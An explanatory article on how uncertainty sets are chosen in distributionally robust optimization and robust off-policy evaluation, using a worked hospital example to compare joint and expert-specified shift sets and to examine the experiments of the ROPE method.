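# Should domain experts define the uncertainty sets used in robust learning, and how can those sets be tested against adversaries?

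## What an uncertainty set is and why its choice matters

Robust learning is a group of methods in statistics and machine learning for building or evaluating a model when the exact conditions of its use are unknown. An ordinary evaluation measures the model's average error on cases like those in its data. A robust evaluation measures its worst error over a collection of possible future conditions, called the uncertainty set. Operations researchers usually call this an ambiguity set, and some authors call it a robustness set. Each member of the set is a probability distribution, which specifies how often every kind of case occurs.

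*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea of an uncertainty set to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf took the worst case over every demand distribution with that mean and variance. Modern sets are more elaborate, but the result still depends on what the modeller includes, so it matters who defines the set and on what grounds.

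### Training and deployment

The training distribution, P, is the probability distribution that produced the training data. The deployment environment is the place, population and practices in which people will use the model, and Q is the distribution of cases there. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift.

Suppose a hospital has a model that diagnoses a disease from patient records. The model misdiagnoses 10% of young patients, who make up 70% of the hospital's cases, and 30% of old patients, who make up the other 30%. Its mean error is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16. A second hospital wants to adopt the model and needs to know whether to expect the same error.

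Experience with medical imaging suggests that the invented hospital should expect something worse. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology. Of these, 81% were less accurate on data from elsewhere, and nearly 25% lost 0.1 or more in area under the curve, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) covers only six studies, but one closely resembles the hospital's situation. In that study, Harper and colleagues tested a neural network on a new cohort of older trauma patients. It detected about the same share of true cases as before (86%, against 85%), but its false-alarm rate among unaffected patients rose from 6% to 30%. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) treats such losses as expected when a model moves to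 a new site, because disease prevalence, referral patterns, coding habits and scanners all differ between sites.

The reviewers offer two possible reasons for the false alarms: anatomical changes in older adults and differences in scan quality. If the network had always done badly on older anatomy, a change in the mix of ages explains the loss in performance. But if the older patients at the new site also had poorer scans, the error among older patients rose too, and the mix of ages explains only part of the loss.

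Statisticians call a change covariate shift when the distribution of the inputs X changes but the distribution of the outcome Y given X stays the same. In concept shift, the distribution of Y given X changes. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) names two sources of concept shift in medicine: standards of care that differ between centres, and unrecorded prognostic factors, such as genomic alterations. In label shift, a disease becomes more or less common but presents with the same symptoms. The boundary between covariate and concept shift depends on what the modeller measures. A change in an unrecorded patient trait looks like concept shift, but it would count as covariate shift if the trait were recorded.

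A hospital that already has records from the new site can measure a model's error there or retrain the model. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) distinguishes this situation from the harder one in which no samples from deployment exist. It cites a test of the harder situation in which several state-of-the-art methods failed to improve predictions of in-hospital death across the hospitals of eICU, a database of intensive-care records. Uncertainty sets are meant for the harder situation, where they are used to estimate how badly a model could perform before any data from the new site are available.

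### The worst case as a game

Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, means choosing or judging a model by its worst expected loss over an uncertainty set. In symbols, the modeller looks for

minimum over models θ of [ maximum over Q in the set of E_Q(loss of θ) ]

where E_Q is the average when cases come from Q. One can read the formula as a game between two players. The modeller picks a model. An imagined opponent, whom the literature calls nature, sees it and picks the distribution in the set on which it does worst. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019) describes the resting point of the game as a pair of choices that neither player would change on learning the other's. When the model already exists and the question is only how bad it could get, the modeller's move drops out and the opponent's remains.

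The answer depends on which distributions the opponent may choose. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) describes two extremes. If the set contains only the true distribution, DRO reduces to ordinary optimization of the average. If it contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, the modeller guards against the single worst outcome. For the hospital, a set containing only P gives an error rate of 0.16. A set containing every distribution gives 1.0, because one of its members is a hospital in which the model misdiagnoses every patient. Neither number is much use to the second hospital, so the modeller has to choose a set between these extremes.

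Kuhn and colleagues connect the use of the worst case, rather than an average over the set, to ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, people choose between an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls and an urn with the same colours in unknown proportion. Many prefer to bet on the known urn, even though the other may offer odds as good or better. This shows that the worst-case rule fits how many people choose, but not that they should choose this way. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe a softer rule, Hurwicz's criterion, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases over the same set, so it still requires choosing a set.

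The worst-case loss over an uncertainty set is at least as large as the expected loss under any distribution in the set. So if the set contains Q, the model's expected loss in deployment cannot exceed this worst case, which is the robust bound. *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) states the same guarantee for rewards, where the worst case is a lower bound on reward instead of an upper bound on loss, and also requires that the set contain the test distribution. If Q lies outside the set, the actual loss may still be below the bound, but nothing guarantees it.

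A bigger set is more likely to contain Q, and its bound is weaker. The modeller pays for safety in usefulness.

### Balls, caps and the variables that may move

The most common uncertainty set is a divergence ball. The modeller picks a measure D(Q‖P) of how far a distribution Q is from P, and includes every Q for which D(Q‖P) is at most some radius δ. One of many possible measures is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. If 45% of patients at the second hospital are old, compared with 30% at the first, and nothing else differs, the total variation between the two hospitals is 0.15.

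A cap on the density ratio defines a similar set that is easier to interpret. It admits every Q for which Q/P is at most 1/α everywhere, for some α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 the cap is 2, so no kind of case may be more than twice as common in deployment as in training. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) starts from an equivalent condition, that Q describes a subpopulation making up at least a share α of P. With a cap of 2, the opponent may therefore choose any half of the training patients and declare that the new hospital's patients look like that half.

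Whatever the value of α, such a cap excludes any kind of case that never occurs under P, because any multiple of zero is still zero. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, point out that data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care, because things happen in intensive care that never happen in an emergency department.

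The modeller must also decide which variables' distributions the adversary may change. Under a joint shift, the distribution of all variables together may change, including the way outcomes depend on inputs. Under a subcovariate shift, only the distribution of some specified inputs Z may change, and the distribution of all other variables given Z stays as it was in training. Singh and colleagues use "subcovariate shift" for a slight generalisation of covariate shift in which Z may be a subset of the inputs.

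### The hospital under two sets

Suppose the cap is 2. Of 100 typical patients from the first hospital, 70 are young, and the model misdiagnoses 7 of them. The other 30 are old, and it misdiagnoses 9 of them.

Under the age-only set, the opponent may change only the proportions of young and old patients, and he wants as many old patients as possible. The worst half of the patients includes all 30 old patients and 20 young ones, so the share of old patients rises to 60% and the bound is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22.

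Under the joint set, the adversary can pick patients one by one, knowing which ones the model misdiagnoses. He takes all 16 misdiagnosed patients and fills the rest of his half with 34 correctly diagnosed ones, so the bound on the error rate is 16/50 = 0.32.

No change in the patients' ages could produce the second figure, 0.32, because even a hospital with only old patients would have an error of 0.30. One distribution that reaches 0.32 has 35% old patients, of whom the model gets 51% wrong, and 65% young patients, of whom it gets 22% wrong. Justifying this bound would require explaining what could make the model do that much worse on both groups at once. Duchi and colleagues prove that the joint bound is always greater than the corresponding bound for shifts in the inputs, unless the inputs completely determine the outcome. They also warn that with a right-or-wrong loss, the joint opponent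 may just put more weight on every misclassified example. Some of those examples are cases that the model would usually get right but got wrong by chance, and the joint set treats them as though they were a population that could move into the district.

The gap between the sets widens with the cap.

| Cap on Q/P | Largest share of old patients in the age-only set | Age-only bound | Joint bound |
|---|---|---|---|
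| 1 | 30% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 45% | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The age-only bound reaches its maximum of 0.30 when every patient is old. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) gives the general rule that an opponent who can set the group proportions without limit will put all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The joint bound is not capped at 0.30 and rises towards 1.

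Suppose 45% of the second hospital's patients are old and the model does as well on each age group as before. The error is 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.19. Old patients are 1.5 times as common as in training, which is within the cap, so the age-only set contains this hospital and the age-only bound of 0.22 holds. The joint bound of 0.32 also holds, but an administrator who saw only that figure might have rejected a model that would have served the hospital tolerably well.

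Suppose instead that the old patients there are also harder to diagnose, with an error of 0.40. The total error is then 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.235, which is above 0.22, so the age-only bound fails. The joint bound still holds, but the hospital is at the limit of the cap, because misdiagnosed old patients were 9% of cases in training and are now 18%, exactly twice as common. If the error among old patients were 0.41, the hospital would fall outside the joint set too, although its total error would still be well under 0.32.

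Raising the cap does not correct a wrong choice of variable. With a cap of 3, the age-only bound would be 0.28, which happens to exceed 0.235. But the hospital would still lie outside the set, because the age-only set contains no distribution in which old patients are harder to diagnose, whatever the cap. If the hospital admitted only old patients, its error would be 0.40, and the age-only bound can never exceed 0.30.

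### Causal graphs and mechanisms

The age-only bound rests on the claim that the error within each age group will stay put. To defend or attack that claim one needs an account of how the data come about, and a causal graph is the usual way to write one down. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The mechanism of a variable is the process that produces it from its causes, written as a conditional distribution. In an illustration that Singh and colleagues use, age affects which treatment a patient gets, and age and treatment together affect the outcome. The joint distribution then splits into three factors:

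P(age) × P(treatment | age) × P(outcome | age, treatment)

Moving from the training hospital to one with older patients changes P(age). If the doctors there also prescribe differently, P(treatment | age) changes too. An invariance assumption is the claim that a given mechanism is the same in training and deployment, and every subcovariate set contains at least one.

Splitting the distribution also lets the modeller ask narrower questions. Subbaswamy and colleagues wanted to know how a diagnostic model would perform if clinicians ordered tests differently for the same patients. In their method, the user chooses which variables keep a fixed distribution, which may vary given those, and how large a subpopulation to search for. When they let all the inputs of a real diagnostic model shift freely, the worst case had a markedly different age distribution from the data, so it mixed a change of patients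 with a change of practice. When they let only the test orders vary, the age distribution stayed the same. They add that the result can be read as the causal effect of a new test-ordering policy only if the fixed variables are enough to account for confounding, meaning common causes of both the test orders and what comes after them.

Data on the inputs alone are not enough to identify which mechanisms have changed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) shows that even in a simple setting, the same covariate shift can arise from several causal scenarios. The second hospital might have more old patients because the town has aged, or because a nearby clinic has started referring its difficult elderly cases. Either way, 45% of its admissions could be old patients. The error among them may well stay at 0.30 if the town has aged, but there is no reason to expect that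 if the increase comes from the clinic's referrals.

### Off-policy evaluation

So far the model has only made predictions, but many medical systems recommend actions. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how well a decision policy would do if doctors followed it. It uses data collected under a different policy, because trying an untested treatment rule on patients may be dangerous or unethical.

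The basic tool is reweighting. Suppose doctors gave a drug to half of their elderly patients, chosen at random, and the new policy gives it to all of them. The evaluator counts each elderly patient who received the drug twice, drops those who did not, and takes the average outcome. The weight is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, here 1/0.5 = 2.

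Standard OPE assumes that only the policy changes, while the patients and the way they respond to treatment stay the same. A robust version drops part of that assumption. After the reweighting, it takes the worst average outcome over an uncertainty set of patient populations. Everything in the hospital example carries over with the signs reversed, because we want a policy's value to be high and a model's loss to be low. The stakes differ somewhat, though. An overly pessimistic bound may lead a hospital to reject a treatment rule that would have helped people, while a set that leaves out the true population may lead it to accept a harmful one.

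### The question of 2022

Singh and colleagues proposed that a human expert should specify which variables may shift, and they built an OPE method around such specifications. Under the heading "Broader implications", they warn that people may rely too heavily on robust results "without adequate scrutiny of the assumptions", such as causal knowledge and uncertainty about future deployment settings. They add that adversaries can manipulate the deployment environment so that the estimated robust values have high errors. They therefore recommend that domain experts inform and validate the design of uncertainty sets that account for such manipulation.

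Nature in DRO is a device for finding the worst case within the uncertainty set. A real adversary, who changes the data or the environment on purpose, is not limited to that set. If he learns that the hospital has guarded only against a change in patients' ages, he can leave the ages alone and make the old patients harder to diagnose, for instance by steering particular referrals. The age-only bound would then falsely reassure the hospital, and a check of the age distribution would not reveal the problem.

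The conclusion about experts is harder to assess, because the causal knowledge that needs scrutiny is the sort of thing an expert supplies. In the hospital case, an expert presumably said that only the ages would change. Asking experts to validate the set as well may add a second opinion or repeat the first, depending on which experts are asked and what evidence they see. Singh and colleagues did not test this part of their advice; their experiments compare sets that suit a known shift with broader ones.

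There are three serious candidates to define the set. One is the domain expert, who knows facts such as that a district is ageing or that a laboratory is about to change its assay, some of which no dataset yet contains. An expert would give the second hospital something like the age-only set with a cap of 2.

The set can also come from data. A modeller can choose the radius of a ball by statistical rules or from how much hospitals have differed in the past. Kuhn and colleagues describe a set of all distributions that pass a standard goodness-of-fit test against the observed sample. Building such a set requires no opinion about the future, but the set protects only against having too few patients in the sample, which is a narrower problem than the hospital's. With a fixed significance level, the set shrinks towards P as the sample grows, even if the next hospital's patient distribution is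 very different from P.

The remaining candidate is causal invariance. The modeller argues from the causal graph that certain mechanisms will stay the same and lets the rest change without limit. For the hospital, that would mean assuming the error within each age group stays the same and allowing any mix of ages. The bound would then be 0.30, and the modeller wouldn't have to choose a cap. If the error among old patients rises to 0.40, neither this bound nor the expert's is still guaranteed.

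## The case for letting domain experts name what may change

The worst case over a joint set often comes from a distribution that nobody expects to see, like the one that produces the hospital's joint bound of 0.32. If an expert can say that only the patients' ages will change, the modeller can drop every distribution in which anything else changes. If the expert is right, the smaller set still contains the distribution that actually occurs.

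The difference between the two bounds can change a decision. Suppose the first hospital is evaluating a new treatment rule, under which 90% of young patients and 70% of old patients would recover. With 30% old patients, the value of the rule is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.84. With a cap of 2, its worst value is 0.78 over the age-only set and 0.68 over the joint set. If 75% of patients at the second hospital recover under present practice, an administrator who trusts the joint bound will keep the present practice. If the expert is right that only the age mix changes, some patients there who would have recovered under the new rule will not recover.

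Singh and colleagues base their case on the claim that joint sets often give very pessimistic estimates, which rule out useful policies. Others made similar complaints before and after their paper. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, blamed overly cautious solutions on the usual way of building sets from statistical confidence regions. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have worked harder on making sets large enough than on the risk of making them too large, and gives the example of investors who give up substantial returns because their risk set is overly cautious. However, Petrik and Russell's remedy does not require anyone to rule out variables. They use Bayesian inference to choose the size and position of the set, and report better solutions with the same guarantee. So some of the pessimism may come from poorly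 built sets, which a modeller can fix without an expert's help.

A joint set can also be useless for choosing between policies. Mu, Chandak and colleagues, in *Factored DRO* (2022), find that the problem Duchi and colleagues describe for right-or-wrong losses also occurs for policies with success-or-failure outcomes. With a cap of 2, the joint opponent doubles every policy's failure rate, so the policy with the fewest failures in training also has the best joint bound. Compare the rule above with a second rule under which 82% of patients recover at any age. The first rule has the higher average (0.84 against 0.82) and the higher joint bound (0.68 against 0.64). The second has the higher age-only bound (0.82 against 0.78), because a change in patients' ages cannot lower its recovery rate. The joint set makes both rules look worse without changing which one the hospital picks, while the age-only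 set reveals a real weakness in the first.

Singh and colleagues say that a domain expert can easily specify which variables may shift, but may be unsure how far. In their method, Robust OPE (ROPE), the expert therefore names the variables, and the size of the shift is a separate setting. Mu and colleagues, by contrast, write that there is often expert opinion about the largest shift that may occur. In their method, the user sets two limits, one on changes in the population and one on changes in how people respond.

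### How many features shift

There is little point in asking which variables will change if nearly all of them change whenever a model is used in a new place or period. Singh and colleagues examined three real datasets: census records from 10 US states, business loans from before and after 2006, and intensive-care records from 11 hospitals. For each pair of places or periods, they tested whether each feature's distribution, given all the other features, differed between the two. In the loan data, 4 of the 28 features (14%) had shifted. A few pairs of states differed in every census feature, but in all other comparisons only some of the features had shifted.

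The test suits the purpose because, if only the distribution of Z changes and everything else given Z stays the same, it should flag features in Z and no others. But it compares features only with one another, so it cannot detect a change in how the outcome depends on them, and ROPE assumes there is no such change. The test can also miss a shift when the sample is small.

The count also requires data from before and after the shift, and an expert making a forecast has only the earlier data. Nobody asked a loan officer in 2005 to name the four features. The result is good evidence that knowing which variables will move would often be useful, but it doesn't yet show that experts know this.

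### ROPE for a single decision

The simpler version of ROPE applies to contextual bandits, where a decision-maker sees some facts about a case, takes one action and observes only that action's outcome. A doctor choosing a first dose of a drug is one example. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021) introduced the method's predecessor, RISe, which describes the permitted shifts as causal interventions.

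The expert first names the features Z whose distribution may change. Apart from the policy, the calculation holds everything else fixed given Z, as in any subcovariate shift. If Z is age and older patients have more kidney disease, the opponent can make kidney disease more common overall by increasing the share of older patients, but not among patients of the same age.

The evaluator then reweights the records to correct for the new policy. Suppose the first hospital has records of 140 young and 60 old patients, and its doctors gave a drug to a random half of each group. Of the 70 young patients who received it, 63 recovered, and of the 30 old patients who received it, 21 recovered. The new policy gives the drug to everyone, so each treated patient counts twice. The weighted average outcome is 2 × 63/140 = 0.90 for the young and 2 × 21/60 = 0.70 for the old, the same figures used above.

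What remains is to find the worst mix of ages. There are infinitely many mixes to consider, but a result from convex duality, which turns a search over distributions into a search over a few numbers, reduces the problem to finding one number η:

worst value = maximum over η of [ η − (1/α) × E_P( max(η − m(Z), 0) ) ]

Here m(Z) is the weighted average outcome among patients with features Z, and 1/α is the cap. The opponent gives as much weight as the cap allows to groups whose average is below the cut-off η, and gives the remaining weight to the group at the cut-off. In the example, α is 0.5 and the best η is 0.90, so the formula gives 0.90 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.78.

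ROPE is less pessimistic than a joint method because it averages within each value of Z before taking the worst case, so the adversary cannot single out the patients who did not recover.

That averaging is easy with two age groups but hard when Z is a continuous measurement, since each exact value may occur only once. Singh and colleagues then use a bound from Duchi and colleagues that assumes outcomes change smoothly with Z, which allows patients with similar values to be used in place of exact matches. The user has to choose a constant that sets how smooth the change is assumed to be. Singh and colleagues set it to 1 in one experiment and 0.01 in another, so a ROPE estimate can depend on a technical setting as well as on the expert.

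The user also has to choose α. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the training data has equal numbers of young and old patients, and at least 40% of the future population is old. They suggest setting α to 0.8, which gives a cap of 1.25. The share of old patients can then range from 37.5% to 62.5%, so the set includes a population with 40% old patients. To choose α, they recommend looking at the demographic statistics of the intended hospitals.

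### ROPE for a sequence of decisions

Treatment in intensive care involves many decisions, each of which affects the next. A Markov decision process describes this as a set of states, such as combinations of vital signs. In each state, the policy chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the patient's condition. The patient then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The value of a state is the expected total of future rewards, where a discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight.

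In this setting, what may differ at the new hospital is how patients move between states. The robust Bellman equation defines the worst-case value of each state s in terms of the states that may follow it:

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ × minimum over P in U(s, π(s)) of E_P[ V(s′) ]

The policy π picks the action π(s), r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and U(s, a) is the uncertainty set for what happens after action a in state s. The evaluator starts with a value of zero for every state and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

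ROPE uses the expert's statement to define U. It splits the next state into the features the expert has named, s¹, and the rest, s². The probabilities of s¹ may change within the cap, but the rewards and the probabilities of s² given s¹ stay as they were in training. The evaluator first uses the training data to average V over s² for each value of s¹, then takes the worst case over the allowed probabilities of s¹. The single-decision version follows the same order.

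The equation works only if the sets for different states and actions are independent, a condition called rectangularity. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains that the opponent may then choose the worst probabilities for each state and action regardless of his choices elsewhere. This makes the worst case faster to compute. For general sets without rectangularity, finding the worst case for a given policy can be NP-hard, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), so no known method stays fast on large problems.

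It also brings back some of the pessimism that ROPE is meant to remove. Suppose an expert on sepsis says that blood sugar may fluctuate more at the new hospital, by the same amount for all diabetics. ROPE cannot use the second half of that statement. Its opponent can make blood sugar volatile in the states where that does the most harm and keep it stable in the others, although no hospital's patients behave like that.

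Singh and colleagues also state a theorem that the error from estimating the transition probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations for each state and action. The theorem applies to sets defined by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the distance between distributions, and not to the cap used in the experiments. The derivation in the appendix also contains a term √(2δ), where δ is the radius of the set. The theorem omits this term, which does not shrink with more data, so the printed proof does not show that the error goes to zero.

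### The bandit experiments

For the first test, Singh and colleagues generated 2,000 artificial records, each with two features, a yes-or-no treatment, and a numerical outcome. One feature clusters around +10 and −10, and they created the shift by changing the share of records in each cluster. They evaluated a policy that assigns treatment more readily than the one used in the records, and found its true value from 20,000 records of the shifted environment. The joint baseline follows *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020). A second baseline corrects only for the change of policy, and a third makes no correction.

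ROPE had the lowest error when the shift was moderate, and the uncorrected average did well when there was almost no shift. When the shift was large, the joint set beat ROPE, even though ROPE had the right variable. The level was 0.8, which set the cap at 1.25, so a large shift fell outside ROPE's set, and the lower joint estimate happened to be closer to the truth. Singh and colleagues conclude that choosing the level is a challenging open problem. Their result also weakens the idea that an expert can leave the size of the shift to someone else.

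Singh and colleagues measure success by the mean squared error between the robust estimate and the true value, which is a little odd for a bound. The robust estimate should lie below the true value, so only an estimate that is too high breaks the guarantee. But squared error is the same whether the estimate is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low.

The second test used data from real patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies a lot between people. The dataset records the correct dose for each of 5,528 patients, so one can check any dosing policy against it. A policy earns 1 for a correct dosing decision and 0 otherwise. Singh and colleagues trained a policy on one part of the data, then removed some of the test patients whose race was recorded. This raised the share of test patients whose race is listed as unknown, for whom the policy does worse. They specified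 race in ROPE as a variable that might shift.

ROPE's error was lower than that of both the joint method and the correction for policy alone. The joint method's error was about 0.7, which is too large to fit on the plot and suspiciously high. On a scale from 0 to 1, a cap of 1.25 can raise the share of wrong doses by at most a quarter. That lowers a policy's average by at most 0.25, which gives a squared error of at most about 0.06. If the joint method used the same cap, most of its error must come from something else. A likely cause is that its opponent works on reweighted records, where a few patients carry large weights, and can discard just those patients. If so, the experiment exaggerates how pessimistic a joint set of this size has to be.

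The design also guarantees that the assumption ROPE depends on holds. The test patients come from the same dataset as the others, so the policy performs as well as before within each racial category, apart from chance variation. At a real second hospital, "unknown" might cover a different group of people, for example if clerks there record race only when a patient volunteers it.

### The simulator experiments

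The other two tests used simulated sequences of decisions. In the cliffwalking domain, an agent moves at random over a 6 × 6 grid, loses 1 point per step and 100 for falling off a cliff, and sometimes slips towards the edge. The probability of slipping varies between environments. Singh and colleagues added a second feature, random noise with small random penalties attached, to give ROPE something to exclude. ROPE lets only the movement on the grid change, while the joint method lets the noise change too.

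The sepsis simulator has three kinds of treatment and 1,440 states made up of four vital signs and diabetic status. Discharge earns +1 and death −1. The policy under evaluation came from data in which 20% of patients were diabetic, and the concern was how it would perform at a hospital where the share of diabetics and the fluctuations in their glucose were different. ROPE lets only the glucose dynamics change.

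The results are averages over ten runs.

| Domain | Level (cap) | Value without robustness | Value over the joint set | Value with ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliffwalking | 0.8 (1.25) | −1136 | −1222 | −1191 |
| Cliffwalking | 0.4 (2.5) | −1136 | −1448 | −1416 |
| Sepsis | 0.8 (1.25) | −0.037 | −0.939 | −0.662 |

ROPE is less pessimistic in every row, but this result was almost inevitable. When only Z changes, the ratio Q/P for a whole record equals the ratio for Z, so at the same cap ROPE's set is always part of the joint set. The minimum over part of a set cannot be lower than the minimum over all of it. Apart from estimation error, the experiments could only measure the size of the gap.

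In cliffwalking, the gap is about 31 points at both levels. This removes 37% of the joint set's penalty at the milder level but only 10% at the stricter level, so naming the right variable helps much less here when that variable can change a lot.

The gap in the sepsis simulator is larger, at 0.277, but the ROPE estimate also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.148 against 0.006 for the joint method. The improvement is also unlikely to change a decision. Since death is the only source of negative reward, a value of −0.662 means at least 66% of patients die in the worst case. A hospital that would reject the policy at −0.939 would presumably also reject it at −0.662.

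Singh and colleagues do not report the policy's actual value in a changed hospital or a changed grid, so nobody can say whether −0.662 is a valid bound, or whether it is closer to the truth than −0.939. The change they describe also involves more than glucose dynamics, and ROPE's set, as they define it, does not cover a change in the share of arriving patients who are diabetic.

### Who played the expert

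The paper's title refers to "human inputs", but the paper mentions no clinician or other outside expert who supplied any. Singh and colleagues decided what would shift in each experiment and gave ROPE the matching variable. This is a reasonable way to check that the algorithm works. It tests the claim that correct advice tightens the bound, but it assumes that the advice is correct.

The bandit experiments add to the mathematics because the authors could compare each estimate with a known answer. They show that when the advice is right and the level roughly suits the shift, ROPE can land closer to the true value than the joint method. A stronger test would be to have clinicians name the variables before they see any data from the new site.

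Experts could also help at a later stage. In the workshop talk *Combining Statistical methods with Human Input for Evaluation and Optimization*, Doshi-Velez, who co-wrote ROPE, describes asking people to eliminate or validate specific sources of sensitivity in an off-policy evaluation. The expert then judges a concrete finding, such as that the result depends on glucose levels, and doesn't have to list everything that might change.

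### Work since 2022

Independent work supports treating uncertainty feature by feature. In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) build a separate uncertainty set for each component of the state. In one example, a computer network, a machine's chance of failing depends only on its own condition and that of its neighbours. In an aircraft-collision problem, their best method needed 60,000 simulated trajectories to reach a guarantee that required a million with a method that ignores such structure. An engineer could supply this structure. However, the sets themselves come from data and cover errors in estimating an environment that stays the same, so these results are not evidence about whether anyone can predict how an environment will change.

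Other researchers doubt that the variables ROPE allows to move are the ones that need a worst case. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, agree that joint sets can be unnecessarily conservative, but they point out that researchers can often observe the covariates in the target environment and correct for the shift directly. The second hospital could count its old patients. If they make up 45% and the recovery rates hold, the value of the first treatment rule is 0.45 × 0.70 + 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.81, and the bound of 0.78 is unnecessary. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift*, develop this approach for learning a policy from full records at one site and only covariates at another. They add a sensitivity analysis for cases where the outcomes may shift too.

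*Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) instead makes the regression that predicts rewards robust, so no expert has to name the variables that may change.

These alternatives leave ROPE a narrower role than the one it was proposed for. It is still useful when there is no second hospital to count patients in, for instance when a developer plans to sell a system to many hospitals, or when a hospital wants to know whether a policy will still work as its district's population ages over the next ten years. The expert's forecast is also hardest to check in these cases.

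Wang and colleagues' own set reverses ROPE's assumption by keeping the population fixed and letting the outcomes for a given kind of patient change. In a simulation with 19,500 training records, they compared their method with the joint method that served as ROPE's baseline. Their policy's worst-case reward over their own set was 0.168, compared with 0.062 for the joint policy. When they generated shifted test data at random at the same distance from the original, the worst-case rewards were 0.217 and 0.202, an advantage of only 7%. As with ROPE, the restricted method's advantage is larger when the measure of success matches the restriction.

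Both groups of researchers object that joint sets are too broad, but each excludes the kind of change that the other considers essential. Only ROPE's set can contain an increase in old patients at the second hospital, and only Wang and colleagues' set can contain a worse response to treatment among the old patients there.

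## Turning an expert's statement into a set of distributions

Defining an uncertainty set takes more than naming the right variable. If a clinician says that testing practice may differ at the next hospital, the modeller still has to decide what stays the same when testing changes, which patients the change may affect, and how large it may be. Different choices give very different bounds.

Testing practice matters because a diagnostic model can learn from the fact that a doctor ordered a test, as well as from the result. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that doctors often order laboratory tests because they suspect something, and test more often as disease gets worse. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Severely ill patients (class 4 on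 the anaesthetists' scale of physical health) had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1). A test order is therefore a useful sign of disease as long as doctors keep ordering tests as they did in the training data.

The crudest model of this kind diagnoses the disease in everyone who has had the test and in nobody else. The training hospital has 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, and its doctors test 80 of the sick and 20 of the healthy. The model misses the 20 untested sick patients and wrongly diagnoses the 20 tested healthy ones, so its error is 40/200 = 0.20.

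The most direct translation of the clinician's statement is a subcovariate shift in test orders, the form ROPE uses. In this set, 80% of tested patients and 20% of untested patients are sick at every hospital, so the error is 0.20 whatever the testing rate. But if the next hospital tests 80% of its patients instead of 50%, the set implies that 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of all its patients are sick, as if ordering more tests made more people ill.

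*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a badly chosen factorisation implies that a change in testing alters the patients' ages. The clinician presumably meant that doctors may order tests differently for the same patients. In that case, the mechanism P(test order | disease) changes and the share of sick patients stays at 50%.

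### The worst subsample

Subbaswamy and colleagues call the variables that the user holds fixed immutable (I), those that may vary mutable (W), and all the others dependent (V). They split the distribution into three factors:

P(I) × P(W | I) × P(V | W, I)

Only the middle factor may change. For the clinician's statement, I contains disease status and demographics, W contains the test orders, and V contains the rest, such as vital signs and test results.

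The method then looks for the share α of patients with the highest average loss. It must select them by I and W alone and take the same share from every group with the same I, so that the mix of ages and diseases stays unchanged. The cap of 1/α therefore applies within each group.

With α = 0.5, the method selects 50 of the 100 sick patients and 50 of the 100 healthy ones. The sick group consists of the 20 untested patients, whom the model misses, and 30 tested ones. The healthy group consists of the 20 tested patients and 30 untested ones. The worst-case hospital therefore tests 60% of its sick patients and 40% of its healthy ones, and the model's error there is 0.40.

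The dual formula resembles ROPE's, but each group of patients now has its own cut-off:

worst loss = minimum over η of E_P[ η(I) + (1/α) × max(μ(W, I) − η(I), 0) ]

μ(W, I) is the average loss among patients with the same test orders and immutable variables, and η(I) is the cut-off for their group. Patients above the cut-off go into the subsample. In the example, μ is 1 for sick patients who were not tested and healthy patients who were, and 0 for the others. The best cut-off is 0 in both groups, and the formula gives 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.40.

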